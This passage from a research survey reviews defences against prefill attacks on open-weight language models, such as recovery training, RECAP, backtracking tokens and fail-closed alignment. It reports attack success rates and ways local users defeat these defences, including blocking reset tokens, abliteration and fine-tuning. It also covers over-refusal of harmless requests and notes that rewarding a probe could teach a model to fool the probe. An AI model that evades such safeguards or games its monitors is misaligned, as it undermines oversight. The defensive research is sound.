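J-Anchor, the header probe and header re-insertion all greatly reduce attack success, but their false-refusal rates depend on the judge. J-Anchor has fewer false refusals than the header probe on every model when WildGuard is the judge, and more on every model when DeepSeek is. The probe stops answers partway through, and WildGuard may classify these cut-off answers as refusals while DeepSeek classifies them as attempts to help. The comparison is also biased against header re-insertion, because Yang and colleagues searched for a broader list of refusal phrases on harmless requests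 than on harmful ones.

J-Anchor's main weakness is that it relies on the model to recognise the request as harmful at the start. In a test where an automated attacker worked up to a harmful request over several turns and then used a 500-token prefill, the defence failed to switch on in 16 of 100 conversations. Thirteen of those ended in a harmful answer, compared with one of the other 84. Removing this initial check would cover such cases, but doing so cut Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 87% to 43%. Any-Depth Alignment examines the answer itself, so it has further chances to catch a request that looked harmless at first.

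### Useful to a host, optional for a local user

Both defences read signals inside the model, but the software that runs the model has to carry them out.

A company hosting an open-weight model doesn't have this problem, because its customers can send text, including a prefill if the company allows one, but can't switch off the checks. If its customers never need prefills, the company could reject them. The defences are more useful where customers rely on prefills for legitimate work. The defences also stop many attacks that use only the user's message.

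A local user can leave out either defence, just as they can leave out Howard and colleagues' decoding safeguard. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee safety when the end user controls the deployment. Even if a developer shipped the checks with the model's code, the user could delete them or run the weights in another program.

### Implications for training

A local model can be protected from a prefill only if its weights link recognising harm to refusing. The probe results suggest that developers may not need to teach recognition from scratch, since the information is already available deep into a harmful answer. This fits the mathematical accounts in which training can affect later tokens once the examples include harmful openings followed by refusals. Chua and colleagues try to build the link more directly by training the harmfulness and refusal signals to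 rise together in both the request and the answer.

Zhang and colleagues suggest training special tokens that give a clearer signal than the header, or using the signal as a reward in reinforcement learning. A special token would help a host, but a local user could leave it out. Rewarding the signal could teach the model to change the probe's reading without changing its answers, so developers would need to test the answers separately.

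Reporting prefills appears to be the wrong training target. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim fine-tuned nine models to say that prefilled answers were not theirs and that their own answers were. In all six models with at least 8 billion parameters, the training widened the gap between claiming their own answers and claiming prefilled ones, but the improvement did not carry over to the question about tampering. The training also made most of the models more likely to continue a harmful prefill, by as much as 28.6 percentage points in Gemma-3-27B. The training rewarded only the later report, but the same weights produce both the report and the continuation, so changing one can change the other.

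## Experiments in training models to return to refusal

Training only on ordinary refusals doesn't train a model to stop partway through a harmful answer and refuse. In 2024, Qi and colleagues added what they call safety recovery examples, which show a model doing this, to the training data. Most later work either extends their method or argues that it isn't enough.

### How recovery examples work

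Each training example comes from a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model's answer begins with the first $k$ tokens of $h$, and the model is trained to continue with $r$. The resulting text reads strangely because the refusal can interrupt the harmful answer mid-sentence.

The full objective has two terms:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r),\,k}\big[-\ln P_\theta(r\mid x,h_{\le k})\big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')}\big[-\ln P_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

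The first term is small when the refusal is probable after the request and the harmful fragment. It covers only the tokens of the refusal, so it doesn't train the model to write the fragment. The depth $k$ is 0 half the time, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and is otherwise drawn uniformly from 1 to 100.

The second term preserves helpfulness. Here $x'$ is a harmless instruction from Alpaca, a public training set, and $y'$ is the model's answer to it before the new training, so the term penalises the model for drifting from its earlier answers. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so on average helpfulness has a weight of 0.8, and ordinary refusals and recoveries have 0.1 each.

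Supplying the harmful opening during training gives the model practice in returning to refusal, even if it would rarely write such an opening itself. Young's proposed penalty relies on the same idea.

Qi and colleagues used only 256 triplets. They fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat instead of the base model because Meta had not published its safety training pipeline.

### Results at short depths

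The table shows attack success rates before and after the training. The decoding attack samples answers under many settings. GCG automatically searches for a string that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
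| Varied decoding, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied decoding, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model's predictions for the later tokens of harmful answers also moved much further from the base model's. General quality fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

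The decoding results support the earlier suggestion that a model that can return to refusal after a bad opening would resist resampling as well as prefilling. The gain against GCG was smaller.

Extra refusals of any kind might have helped, so the experiment needs a comparison with training on plain refusals. Lyu and colleagues made that comparison using Qi and colleagues' safety data. When the answer began with 25 harmful tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed in 3.8% of cases after training on refusals that followed a harmful opening, compared with 75.3% after training on plain refusals. For prefills, at least, nearly all of the improvement came from including the harmful openings in training.

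### Longer openings

Qi and colleagues tested only prefills well within the range of depths used in training. Zhang and colleagues tested depths far outside that range. A recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. After 500, the depth used in the comparison with Any-Depth Alignment, it refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

These figures probably understate how often the model avoids harm. Zhang and colleagues looked for a refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so they would count a model as failing if it began refusing after 60 tokens or continued harmlessly without refusing. Even so, the drop between 100 and 500 tokens is too large to dismiss.

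### Training on the worst insertion

Harmful text that appears after a refusal has begun redirects the answers of untreated models about as well as harmful text at the start. Lyu and colleagues tested whether training on harmful openings also protects against such later text, and proposed a way to train against it directly.

Their method has an inner step that looks for a weak point and an outer step that trains the model there. In the inner step, the software takes a refusal, cuts it at 32 random places and adds the same 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each cut. It then scores every resulting fragment $\tau$:

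$$\Phi_\theta(\tau)=H_\theta(\tau)-R_\theta(\tau)$$

$H$ is the average log-probability per token of the next part of the harmful answer. $R$ is the same average for a return to refusal, using whichever of four stock refusal phrases is most likely under the model. A high score means that the model assigns a much higher per-token probability to continuing the harmful answer than to returning to refusal.

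Suppose the harmful continuation has a typical token probability of 0.5 at one cut and the best restart has 0.1. The score is $\ln 0.5-\ln 0.1$, or about 1.6. At another cut the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, and the score is only 0.3. The outer step would train on the first cut, teaching the model to give the refusal from there:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln P_\theta(r\mid x,\tau^*)\big],\qquad \tau^*=\arg\max_{\tau}\Phi_\theta(\tau)$$

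The worst cut changes as the model improves, so the software has to keep searching for it. As in Qi and colleagues' objective, a second term on harmless instructions keeps the model helpful.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 25 harmful tokens first and 100 second.

| Training | Harmful text opens the answer | Harmful text follows part of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% / 84.3% | 76.6% / 85.8% |
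| Harmful openings | 3.8% / 20.9% | 18.4% / 34.3% |
| Worst insertions | 6.5% / 21.2% | 2.7% / 5.9% |

Training on prefills partly reduced failures on insertions. Training on insertions removed most of the remaining failures and was only slightly less effective against ordinary prefills. The other two models tested showed similar results on insertions but mixed results on prefills. With 100-token prefills, insertion training did better than prefill training on Llama-3.1-8B (23.1% against 29.0%, where lower is better) and worse on Gemma-2-9B (29.2% against 22.6%).

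The comparison is slightly unfair to Qi and colleagues, because their method varied the length of the opening, while Lyu and colleagues always used 50 tokens. It also doesn't show how much the search for the worst cut matters, because it doesn't include a version trained on randomly chosen cuts. The scoring is again based on refusal phrases.

In the table, after insertion training, 100 harmful tokens succeed 5.9% of the time inside a refusal and 21.2% at the start of the answer. A possible reason is that the training target is the same refusal that the harmful text interrupted, so the model can learn to return to wording that is still in its context. When the harmful tokens start the answer, as in an ordinary prefill, there is no earlier refusal to return to.

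### A chance to refuse at every token

A recovery example contains one switch from harmful text to refusal. In concurrent work on the same problem, *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan and colleagues (2024) decided that one switch was too few. They had tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 800 prompts from six kinds of attack and found that its refusals came in the first five tokens 478 times and later only twice.

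Their method, decoupled refusal training, adds a second term to the recovery loss:

$$-\ln P_\theta(r\mid x,h_{<k})\;-\;\sum_{t=1}^{|h|}\ln P_\theta(\text{sorry}\mid x,h_{<t})$$

The first term trains the model on a recovery example, in which the refusal can begin at any point in the harmful answer. The second term raises the probability that the next word is "sorry" at every token of the harmful answer, so a 300-token answer trains the model to stop at 300 positions.

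Even a modest chance of stopping at each token makes a long harmful response unlikely. If a model stops with probability $s$ at each token, the probability that it writes $L$ harmful tokens without stopping is $(1-s)^L$. With $s=0.05$, it would write 100 tokens without stopping only 0.6% of the time.

Yuan and colleagues trained base models from the Llama-3 and Mistral families on 60,000 helpful examples and 3,000 harmful requests, then judged the answers by hand. The table shows attack success for Llama-3-70B on the two attacks where the methods differ most. One hides the request in code for the model to complete. The other removes the chat format and turns the request into a statement for the model to continue.

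| Training | Hidden in code | No chat format |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 95.0% |
| With harmful openings | 88.0% | 25.0% |
| With "sorry" at every token | 28.0% | 5.0% |
| With both | 21.5% | 4.0% |

Training on recovery examples alone did not reduce the success of the code attack, in which the harm becomes clear only as the answer unfolds. The token-by-token term reduced it by two-thirds. Direct preference optimization on the same safety data, which included harmful answers, also failed to reduce it. This result is consistent with Lyu and colleagues' theory that direct preference optimization hardly changes the late tokens of harmful answers, but the code format differs from the training data in other ways that could also explain it.

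These attacks change the user's message or the format, so they are weaker evidence about prefills. Yuan and colleagues also tried a prefill aimed at their own method. It apologised, then promised the answer anyway, but the model stayed safe on every request tested. They also checked whether the model gave harmful steps before apologising, and found that it almost always refused before the first one.

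### Reinforcement learning from flawed reasoning

With a reasoning model, a user can also write part of the model's reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended recovery training to this case. Its method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning. For half of the safety prompts, the model has to continue flawed reasoning that another model wrote. This reasoning leans toward helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The reward depends only on the final reply, so the model earns a high reward by abandoning the flawed reasoning.

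This deals directly with the shortage of bad openings in ordinary reinforcement learning. The algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If a model refuses a harmful request in all of, say, four samples, the rewards are equal, so there is nothing to learn and the algorithm discards the prompt. If flawed reasoning leads three of the four samples to comply and the fourth recovers, the fourth gets a value of 1.73 and the others −0.58. The updates apply only to tokens the model wrote itself.

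Peng and colleagues trained two of the models DeepSeek distilled from R1, using 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that look risky and 3,000 mathematics problems. The table gives results for the Llama-based model with 8 billion parameters. Higher numbers are better in every row.

| Test | As released | Ordinary reinforcement learning | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, StrongREJECT | 57.8% | 96.8% | 99.7% |
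| The same, with unsafe reasoning supplied | 45.1% | 79.2% | 98.7% |
| Safe replies, disguised requests | 24.4% | 72.9% | 88.8% |
| Helpfulness on XSTest | 90.4% | 78.0% | 91.9% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 81.0% | 82.2% | 83.6% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model safe when asked directly, but the model scored almost 18 points lower on safety when someone else wrote the start of its reasoning. RECAP nearly closed that gap. The reasoning supplied in the test came from a different model than the reasoning used in training. In a separate run on Qwen3-4B, training text from a Qwen model and from a Llama model gave almost the same results.

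Peng and colleagues also tried harder attacks. When they replaced all of the reasoning, so that the model had to go straight to its reply, 98.1% of replies were still safe, compared with 70.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. In another attack, they let the model recover, then told it to start again and supplied the flawed reasoning again, up to three times in all. The share of safe replies fell only to 97.4%.

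When every harmful request came with flawed reasoning, the model became less safe than when an intermediate share did, apparently because it no longer learned to start safe reasoning unaided. This supports Qi and colleagues' decision to leave half of their safety examples without a harmful opening. Longer passages generally helped more between 100 and 500 words, but at 700 words both safety and helpfulness declined. Supplying *safe* reasoning was worse than supplying none, since the model could get the reward just by following it.

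These scores don't cover everything a local user can read or do, though. The judge's scores and the training reward depended only on the final reply, so a model could count as safe if it wrote out a harmful plan in its reasoning and then refused, as several released models did in Struppek and colleagues' survey. In the prefill tests, the model also writes the whole reply, so they don't cover a user who supplies the reasoning and then the opening of the reply, the combination that worked best on DeepSeek V4 Flash in Brůna and colleagues' tests.

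### A prefill term for other defences

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) combines recovery training with a method for protecting a model against abliteration, which is the paper's main aim. The method trains the model until its hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction that abliteration would remove. The recovery training uses a simple form of Qi and colleagues' idea, in which the model must still refuse after a short agreeable opening. Each training step draws an opening from a list of 86, and the tests use different openings.

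A classifier measured harm by scoring compliance from 0 to 1. Unprotected Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.101 with short agreeable openings. INSEP lowered the score to 0.022, or to 0.062 without the prefill term.

More surprisingly, the prefill term also helped against abliteration. Without the term, harm under the standard version of the attack rose from 0.052 to 0.270. This result comes from one model and three training runs, but it's a good reason to test prefill attacks and abliteration together. A user who can't get past refusal with a prefill will probably try editing the weights next.

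Brugere and colleagues describe the term as portable across defences, but the direct evidence is a single case. ReFAT, an earlier defence against abliteration, had made Qwen2.5-7B much worse at resisting prefills, with a harm score of 0.532. Adding the term reduced the score to 0.199, still about twice that of the model with no defence. Another method, ART, already trains on harmful openings but scored 0.302, so including such examples in training evidently does not guarantee resistance to prefills. A developer who hardens a model against one attack should also check its resistance to others.

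### A general disposition, or a later point of failure

Zhang and colleagues argue that recovery training "merely pushes the failure point deeper", so defenders have to keep lengthening the training examples as attackers lengthen their attacks. Some of the evidence fits this very well. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50-token openings, and it failed 4.2% of the time with 50 harmful tokens and 20.6% with 75. If the model had simply learned to stop when it detected harm, another 25 tokens should have made little difference.

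But protection persisted beyond the trained depth, so the training did more than move the point of failure. Llama-2 with the same training failed 20.9% of the time at twice the trained depth, compared with 84.3% for the version trained on plain refusals. Recovery-trained Gemma still refused about half the time at 500 tokens, where the untreated model almost never did. Protection also transferred to situations that the training left out. Lyu and colleagues' insertions always came after at least one token of refusal, yet the resulting model resisted most plain prefills.

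I read these results as evidence of a partly general tendency to return to refusal, which weakens as the text becomes less like the training examples. Depth is only one way the text can differ from them. If that's right, it makes sense to vary the examples much more. Yuan and colleagues already draw the depth from the whole length of the harmful answer, so their models have no fixed depth limit. Testing one of these models with prefills of 500 tokens or more would do much to settle the dispute.

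Pushing the failure point deeper also has some value, because it makes the user do some extra work. Anyone can type "Sure, here is", but 500 tokens of relevant harmful text are harder to obtain. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a GPT model to produce theirs, and a local user could generate the text with an abliterated model. The user then gains only if the model under attack contains more relevant knowledge than the one that wrote the opening.

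A more serious weakness is that further fine-tuning can easily undo the training. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca, a harmless dataset, and after 50 steps its refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens had fallen from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had reported that their model held up better than the original under harmless fine-tuning, though it remained vulnerable when the data were harmful. Both findings can be true, because a model may still refuse direct requests after it has lost the ability to return to refusal. But people often fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary purposes, and many of them could remove this protection unintentionally.

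### Over-refusal and useful prefills

A model trained to stop at any point in an answer has more chances to stop by mistake. If it wrongly apologises at one token in 1,000, it will interrupt about 26% of harmless answers that are 300 tokens long.

The measured effect on refusals of harmless requests varies widely. Yuan and colleagues' method raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 borderline examples to the training brought the figure down to 18.0%, while average attack success rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. However, the 200 examples came from XSTest itself, so the model had been trained on the same kind of question it was tested on. For Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues' figures show no increase after recovery training (12.8%, against 14.0% before), although they report that the same approach made Llama-2 refuse more harmless requests.

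RECAP did best here, probably because half of its training teaches the model not to refuse. A low harm score can be misleading if the model also refuses harmless requests. In Brugere and colleagues' tests, one competing defence cut the harm score on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, but the resulting model refused 86% of harmless requests. INSEP itself had a weakness on Phi-4, where the model refused about 22% of them.

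The effect on legitimate prefills, which depend on the model continuing text it didn't write, is less clear. Recovery examples pair a harmful opening with a harmful request, so they shouldn't teach the model to abandon a prefill that only sets a data format. But Qi and colleagues' helpfulness examples contain no prefills, and AlpacaEval doesn't use them. The training may be more likely to disrupt a prefill in which a novelist supplies the first lines of a murder scene, because the opening looks harmful even though the request isn't.

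RECAP goes further by training the model to override cautious reasoning on harmless requests. This training might make a model quicker to discard the cautious prefills that Mistral recommends. An easy test would be to supply ordinary formatting, role-play and safety prefills before and after the training and count how often the model follows them.

### Released models

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a released open-weight model was given recovery training. Meta hasn't published its training pipeline for Llama-2, so Qi and colleagues couldn't retrain the model from the start, and nobody outside Meta could check what its training included. A model's behaviour is only a rough guide. The gpt-oss models often returned to refusal when someone else had written the start of their reasoning, as a recovery-trained model would, but this could also be because OpenAI trained them to reason about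 safety rules. In February 2026, more than a year after the first recovery results, Struppek and colleagues found every model in their survey vulnerable to prefills, so if any of those developers used recovery training, it wasn't enough to prevent these attacks.

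## Experiments with self-correction, redundant refusal signals and pretraining

Recovery examples teach a model to turn from a harmful opening to a refusal, but the protection weakens as the opening gets longer. Researchers have also tried to make refusal depend less on the first few tokens by training models to discard harmful text they have already written, to refuse through several internal signals, to behave with a prefill as they would without one, and to judge the safety of text, starting in pretraining. Some of these methods rely only on the weights, while others also require support from the software that runs the model, which a local user controls.

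### A token that discards the answer

A language model can't take back a token it has written. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Chi Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained two models to work around this by emitting a special reset token once an answer had become unsafe, then writing a new answer from the beginning. The software removes everything up to and including the reset token from the displayed answer, but that text stays in the model's context, where it may help the model write something safer.

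Each training example has a request $x$, a safe answer $y^+$ and an unsafe answer $y^-$. Zhang and colleagues cut the unsafe answer at random places until a classifier labelled the fragment $y^-_{\le k}$ unsafe, so that the model would have something to detect before it reset. Supervised fine-tuning then lowered

$$-\ln P_\theta(\text{reset},\,y^+\mid x,\,y^-_{\le k})\;-\;\ln P_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

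The first term is a recovery example with a reset token before the safe answer, and the second is ordinary safety training. Direct preference optimization then taught the model when to reset. In some pairs, the preferred answer resets after an unsafe fragment. In others, it is safe throughout, and the rejected answer resets partway through and turns unsafe. The data contained 1,367 safety pairs and 12,260 general ones.

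Most of the benefit came from the second stage. Llama-3-8B reset on 0.2% of 1,033 harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning alone, and on 49.9% after both stages. After both stages, it gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of the requests, compared with 5.2% for a model trained in the same two stages without resets. For Gemma-2-2B, the unsafe answer rate was 6.1% with resets and 10.8% without. Zhang and colleagues take the high reset rates as a sign that the models sometimes discard harmless text, though the models almost never reset on requests unrelated to safety.

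Those tests used direct requests. The clearest prefill results for this kind of self-correction come from *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025). Its models go back only as far as the harmful passage, to avoid discarding pages of good text because of one bad sentence. The model marks a violation, copies out the passage, writes a replacement and continues. For training, Gemma 2 27B wrote 128,000 questions and answers meant to show an answer turning harmful partway through, with a safe replacement for each harmful passage.

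Sel and colleagues then prefilled the responses of four small Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models to HEx-PHI requests with harmful openings. The ordinary chat versions continued unsafely in 61.0–77.0% of cases, and the BSAFE versions in 5.0–6.3%. On 100 prefills that began helpfully and then turned toxic, training cut the rate from 52–69% to 6–9%.

### Rewarding a model for correcting itself

A model trained on BSAFE's data lost to the ordinary chat version in 71.8% of comparisons on everyday questions. Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, largely removed this loss of quality by starting from the model's own good answers and inserting harmful passages into them. In their simpler correction method, the model emits one token for the type of violation and another for the number of tokens to delete, then continues the original answer.

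Supervised training on 300,000 such examples is followed by reinforcement learning on the model's own output. A second language model checks that output for violations and sets the reward.

| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Writes a safe answer with no deletion | +1.0 |
| Writes something harmful, deletes it and continues well | +1.0 |
| Writes something harmful, deletes it and continues badly | −0.2 |
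| Deletes harmless text | −0.5 |
| Writes something harmful and leaves it in | −1.0 |

The top two rows have the same reward, so a model loses no reward by writing a harmful passage first if it then deletes the passage and continues well. This makes sense if nobody sees the deleted passage. Sel and colleagues describe an extra penalty for reproducing harmful passages from the supervised data, but it doesn't cover new ones.

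The prefill-like test here inserts harmful text into the middle of an answer, much as Lyu and colleagues did. The attack succeeded 68% to 81% of the time on the ordinary chat versions of five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models. Supervised training alone cut this to between 3% and 6%, and adding reinforcement learning left it at 3% to 7%. Reinforcement learning did help with plain harmful requests, reducing their success rate from between 14% and 17% to 1% or 2%. Scores on general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics barely changed.

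The paper also reports large gains against GCG and varied decoding, but the baseline looks wrong. All four success rates for the ordinary chat model exactly match those Qi and colleagues published for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Sel and colleagues do not name among the models in their experiments. The comparison may therefore be between different models.

### Deleted text on a local machine

In all of these methods, the model only marks text for deletion. With backtracking feedback, the harmful passage stays in the model's context and the model continues generating after the special tokens, while separate software removes the passage from what the customer sees. A local user can display every token as the model produces it, so the passage stays visible.

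How much this matters depends on how soon the model corrects itself. A user who supplied a harmful opening already knows what it says, but may learn something from the text the model adds before the reset, which could be two words or most of an answer. An attack success rate calculated only from the corrected answer would leave out this text.

A user who controls decoding can also make the special tokens less likely or block them. Zhang and colleagues treat making them less likely as a useful setting for a host, because resets delay the first visible word by about a second on harmful requests. The strongest reduction they tried made Llama-3-8B twice as unsafe. Sel and colleagues blocked the deletion tokens to measure their effect. Attack success on plain harmful requests rose from 1% to 18%, compared with 24% for the ordinary chat model, so most of the protection came from the tokens. They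 didn't repeat the test with harmful text inserted partway through an answer.

*BSAFE* explicitly assumes that the attacker knows the model's weights and can write the start of its answer, but can't put the special tokens in a prompt or change their probabilities. This could be true of a customer of a company that hosts an open-weight model, but not of someone who runs the model themselves, because the same software that accepts the prefill also controls those probabilities.

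### Several refusal signals instead of one

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* changes how the model represents refusal, without changing decoding. The name comes from engineering, where a fail-closed safety mechanism denies access when part of it breaks. Existing chat models tend to fail open, because removing one direction from their hidden states, as abliteration does, is often enough to stop them refusing.

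The training forces a model to build spares. It begins by searching for a direction whose removal disables refusal. It then removes that direction from every hidden state while training the model to refuse anyway, which the model can do only by some other route. The next round finds a new refusal direction, removes both and trains again, for ten rounds in all. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions found so far, each hidden state $h$ becomes

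$$h' = h - QQ^{\top}h$$

For a single direction, this subtracts the part of $h$ along it. In two dimensions, removing the horizontal direction from $(3, 4)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. The removal happens only on harmful requests and only during training, so the finished model runs on ordinary software. A second loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

The data consist of 5,000 harmful requests with the model's own refusals and 4,700 harmless requests with its own answers. None of the examples contains a harmful opening, so any resistance to prefills must have carried over from ordinary refusals, whereas training on recovery examples instills it directly.

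For some models, a great deal did carry over. The tests supplied the first 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeable answer to 200 harmful requests. Attack success fell from 49.6% to 21.7% when averaged over five models and all lengths, but this average describes none of the models well. Llama-3-8B still gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time, which accounts for more than three-quarters of the remaining successes. The other four models averaged roughly 5% to 6%. For three of them, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, the rate never passed 5.5%, even with 25 tokens.

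Llama-3-8B is a puzzling exception, because by other measures it had the best results in the study. Attacks that changed only the user's message succeeded on an average of 0.5% of requests, the lowest rate of the five models. Removing all ten directions found during training raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. When training removed only the latest direction in each round, the same test raised attack success to 97%.

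One possible explanation is that a model can have several refusal signals that all act at the start of the answer. The training makes the signals redundant within the network, but it doesn't require any of them to act after a different opening, because every example still begins with a refusal. Measuring each direction along a prefill, as Yang and colleagues did for refusal words, would test this. The paper concludes that some models may still need training aimed at prefills.

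The method did better against repeated attempts. As noted earlier, Llama-2-7B fell from 98% to 14% after 7,200 randomly altered prompts, while a version trained on recovery examples ended at 58%. But Gemma-2-2B fell from 82% to 12% with both kinds of training.

Redundancy also partly protects against abliteration. When the researchers searched the redundant version of Llama-3-8B for a new refusal direction and removed it, attack success was 17.0%, compared with 93.0% for the original model. Recovery training gave a similar result on Llama-3-8B, at 16.0%. On Gemma-2-9B, attack success after a new search was 22.5% with recovery training and 0% with redundancy. A determined user could repeat the search, remove several directions at once or fine-tune the model.

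The effect on harmless requests varied by model. On 50 XSTest questions that sound alarming but are harmless, Llama-3-8B answered 92%, down from 98%, while Llama-2-7B fell from 72% to 46%. The training included 200 other XSTest questions, which probably inflates these figures. None of the models tested reasons before answering, so the results may not apply to most leading open-weight models, which do.

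### Training a model to ignore the prefill

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* trains a model to behave with a prefill as it does without one. If the model refuses a request when asked directly, that refusal is a better target than the answer a prefill leads to. The method offers little for a model that rarely refuses anything, because the target is only as good as the model's direct answer.

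The most successful variant compares output probabilities. Let $P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)$ be the original model's distribution for the first token of its answer, with no prefill. For a prefill of $k$ tokens, training lowers

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat{y}_{1:j})\big)$$

At each step through the prefill, the trained model should predict the first token the original model would have produced in its response. For a harmful request, this is usually the start of a refusal. The effect resembles that of Yuan and colleagues' training on "sorry" at every token, except that the target comes from the original model instead of being a fixed word.

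The other three variants compare internal activity with and without the prefill. One uses hidden states, another attention patterns, and the third the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information from earlier ones. All three had worked against misleading text in a user's message, but they provide almost no training signal against a prefill. They compare only the tokens that both inputs share, which come before the prefill, and a transformer's activity at one token can't depend on later ones. The two sets of activity are therefore identical before training starts. Feed-forward training also made the model less coherent, so the researchers combined it with the output method.

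The training data paired harmful requests from ClearHarm with 23 prefills each, which followed Struppek and colleagues' strategies. The test used 50 prefilled requests based on AdvBench. The table shows the prefill attack rate, which is how many percentage points a prefill adds to the compliance rate.

| What the training compares | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 52 | 36 |
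| Hidden states | 50 | 80 |
| Attention patterns | 46 | 36 |
| Output probabilities | 0 | 0 |
| Feed-forward activity and output probabilities | 0 | 0 |

The two zeros in the last row probably come from the output comparison, since it gave the same scores alone. Gemma's rise to 80 is harder to explain, because the model should hardly have changed if comparing hidden states gives no signal. Something else in that training must have affected it. Comparing hidden states also cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 59.4% to 50.6%, while comparing outputs lowered it by less than one point.

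A score of zero is not conclusive, because with no successes in 50 tests the true rate could still be about 6%. The score also subtracts the direct rate, so a model that complied with everything would score zero. To prevent this, the researchers added a small amount of training on plain refusals, so that the model didn't become consistent by complying both with and without a prefill. Publishing both rates for every version would settle what a zero score means, as would testing longer prefills and prefills tailored to the trained model.

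Training Gemma against other problems also reduced prefill attacks somewhat. On a test based on ClearHarm, the attack rate fell from 52 points to 34 after training against flattery, and to 40 after training to stay calm when users kept rejecting its answers. The side effects of the calmness training are unclear, because the paper reports the same figures (49% before, 87% after) as an attack success rate in one place and a refusal rate in another.

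This method doesn't depend on who runs the decoding, because the finished model needs no special tokens or checks. But it might interfere with legitimate prefills. All the prefills used in training are harmful, and the tests don't show whether the model still continues a prefill that only sets a data format.

### Safety judgments in the pretraining text

All the methods so far start from a model that has finished pretraining. Safety Reflection Pretraining, introduced in *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), changes pretraining itself. It splits each pretraining document into passages of up to about 100 words. A small classifier adds a label after each passage, marking it safe or unsafe and giving a category if it is unsafe. An end-of-text marker follows every unsafe label. The model learns to produce these labels as it generates text, and to stop after an unsafe one.

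Li and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on conversations with verdicts in the same format. To test prefilling, they started the model's answer to each of 330 HEx-PHI requests with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. They also trained versions with verdicts at only one stage or at neither.

| Where the training text has verdicts | No refusal phrase | Harmful answer |
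|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 91.9% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 91.1% | 65.5% |
| Fine-tuning only | 31.2% | 17.7% |
| Both | 10.9% | 7.5% |

Verdicts in pretraining made no difference unless fine-tuning also included them. Verdicts in fine-tuning alone produced most of the fall, from 64.2% to 17.7%, and adding them to pretraining cut what remained by more than half. Pretraining probably helped because it shows the model far more kinds of text. The model with verdicts at both stages recognised 91.2% of unsafe answers, compared with 80.4% with verdicts only in fine-tuning.

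The fine-tuning data included recovery examples, apparently for every version, but the model without verdicts still gave harmful answers to almost two-thirds of the prefilled requests. This is a much weaker result than Qi and colleagues got by adding recovery examples to Llama-2-7B-Chat. This model was smaller, and the judge counted any willingness to help as harmful, so the results aren't directly comparable.

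The main test used a prefill of twenty characters, which is only a few tokens, so it provides little evidence about long prefills. Regular verdicts should help against those, since the model has a new chance to stop after each passage. Under the same attack, a smaller model gave harmful answers 21.2% of the time with verdicts every 100 words, compared with 39.4% with verdicts every 300 words.

A local user would still see whatever the model wrote before its next verdict. In the examples Li and colleagues print, that text ranged from a few words to a sentence. Generation also stops only if the software halts at the end marker, and a user who edits the transcript can edit the verdicts too.

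Li and colleagues assume a closed service, whose customers can send requests and submit data for fine-tuning but can't access the weights. In their fine-tuning tests, the provider mixes about 30 of its own examples into the customer's data and uses a chat template that prompts the model for a verdict. With these measures, the rate of harmful answers was 0% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Without them, as on a local machine, the rates were 20.8% and 79.5%. Li and colleagues state that the method fails in this open setting.

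### What filtering leaves behind

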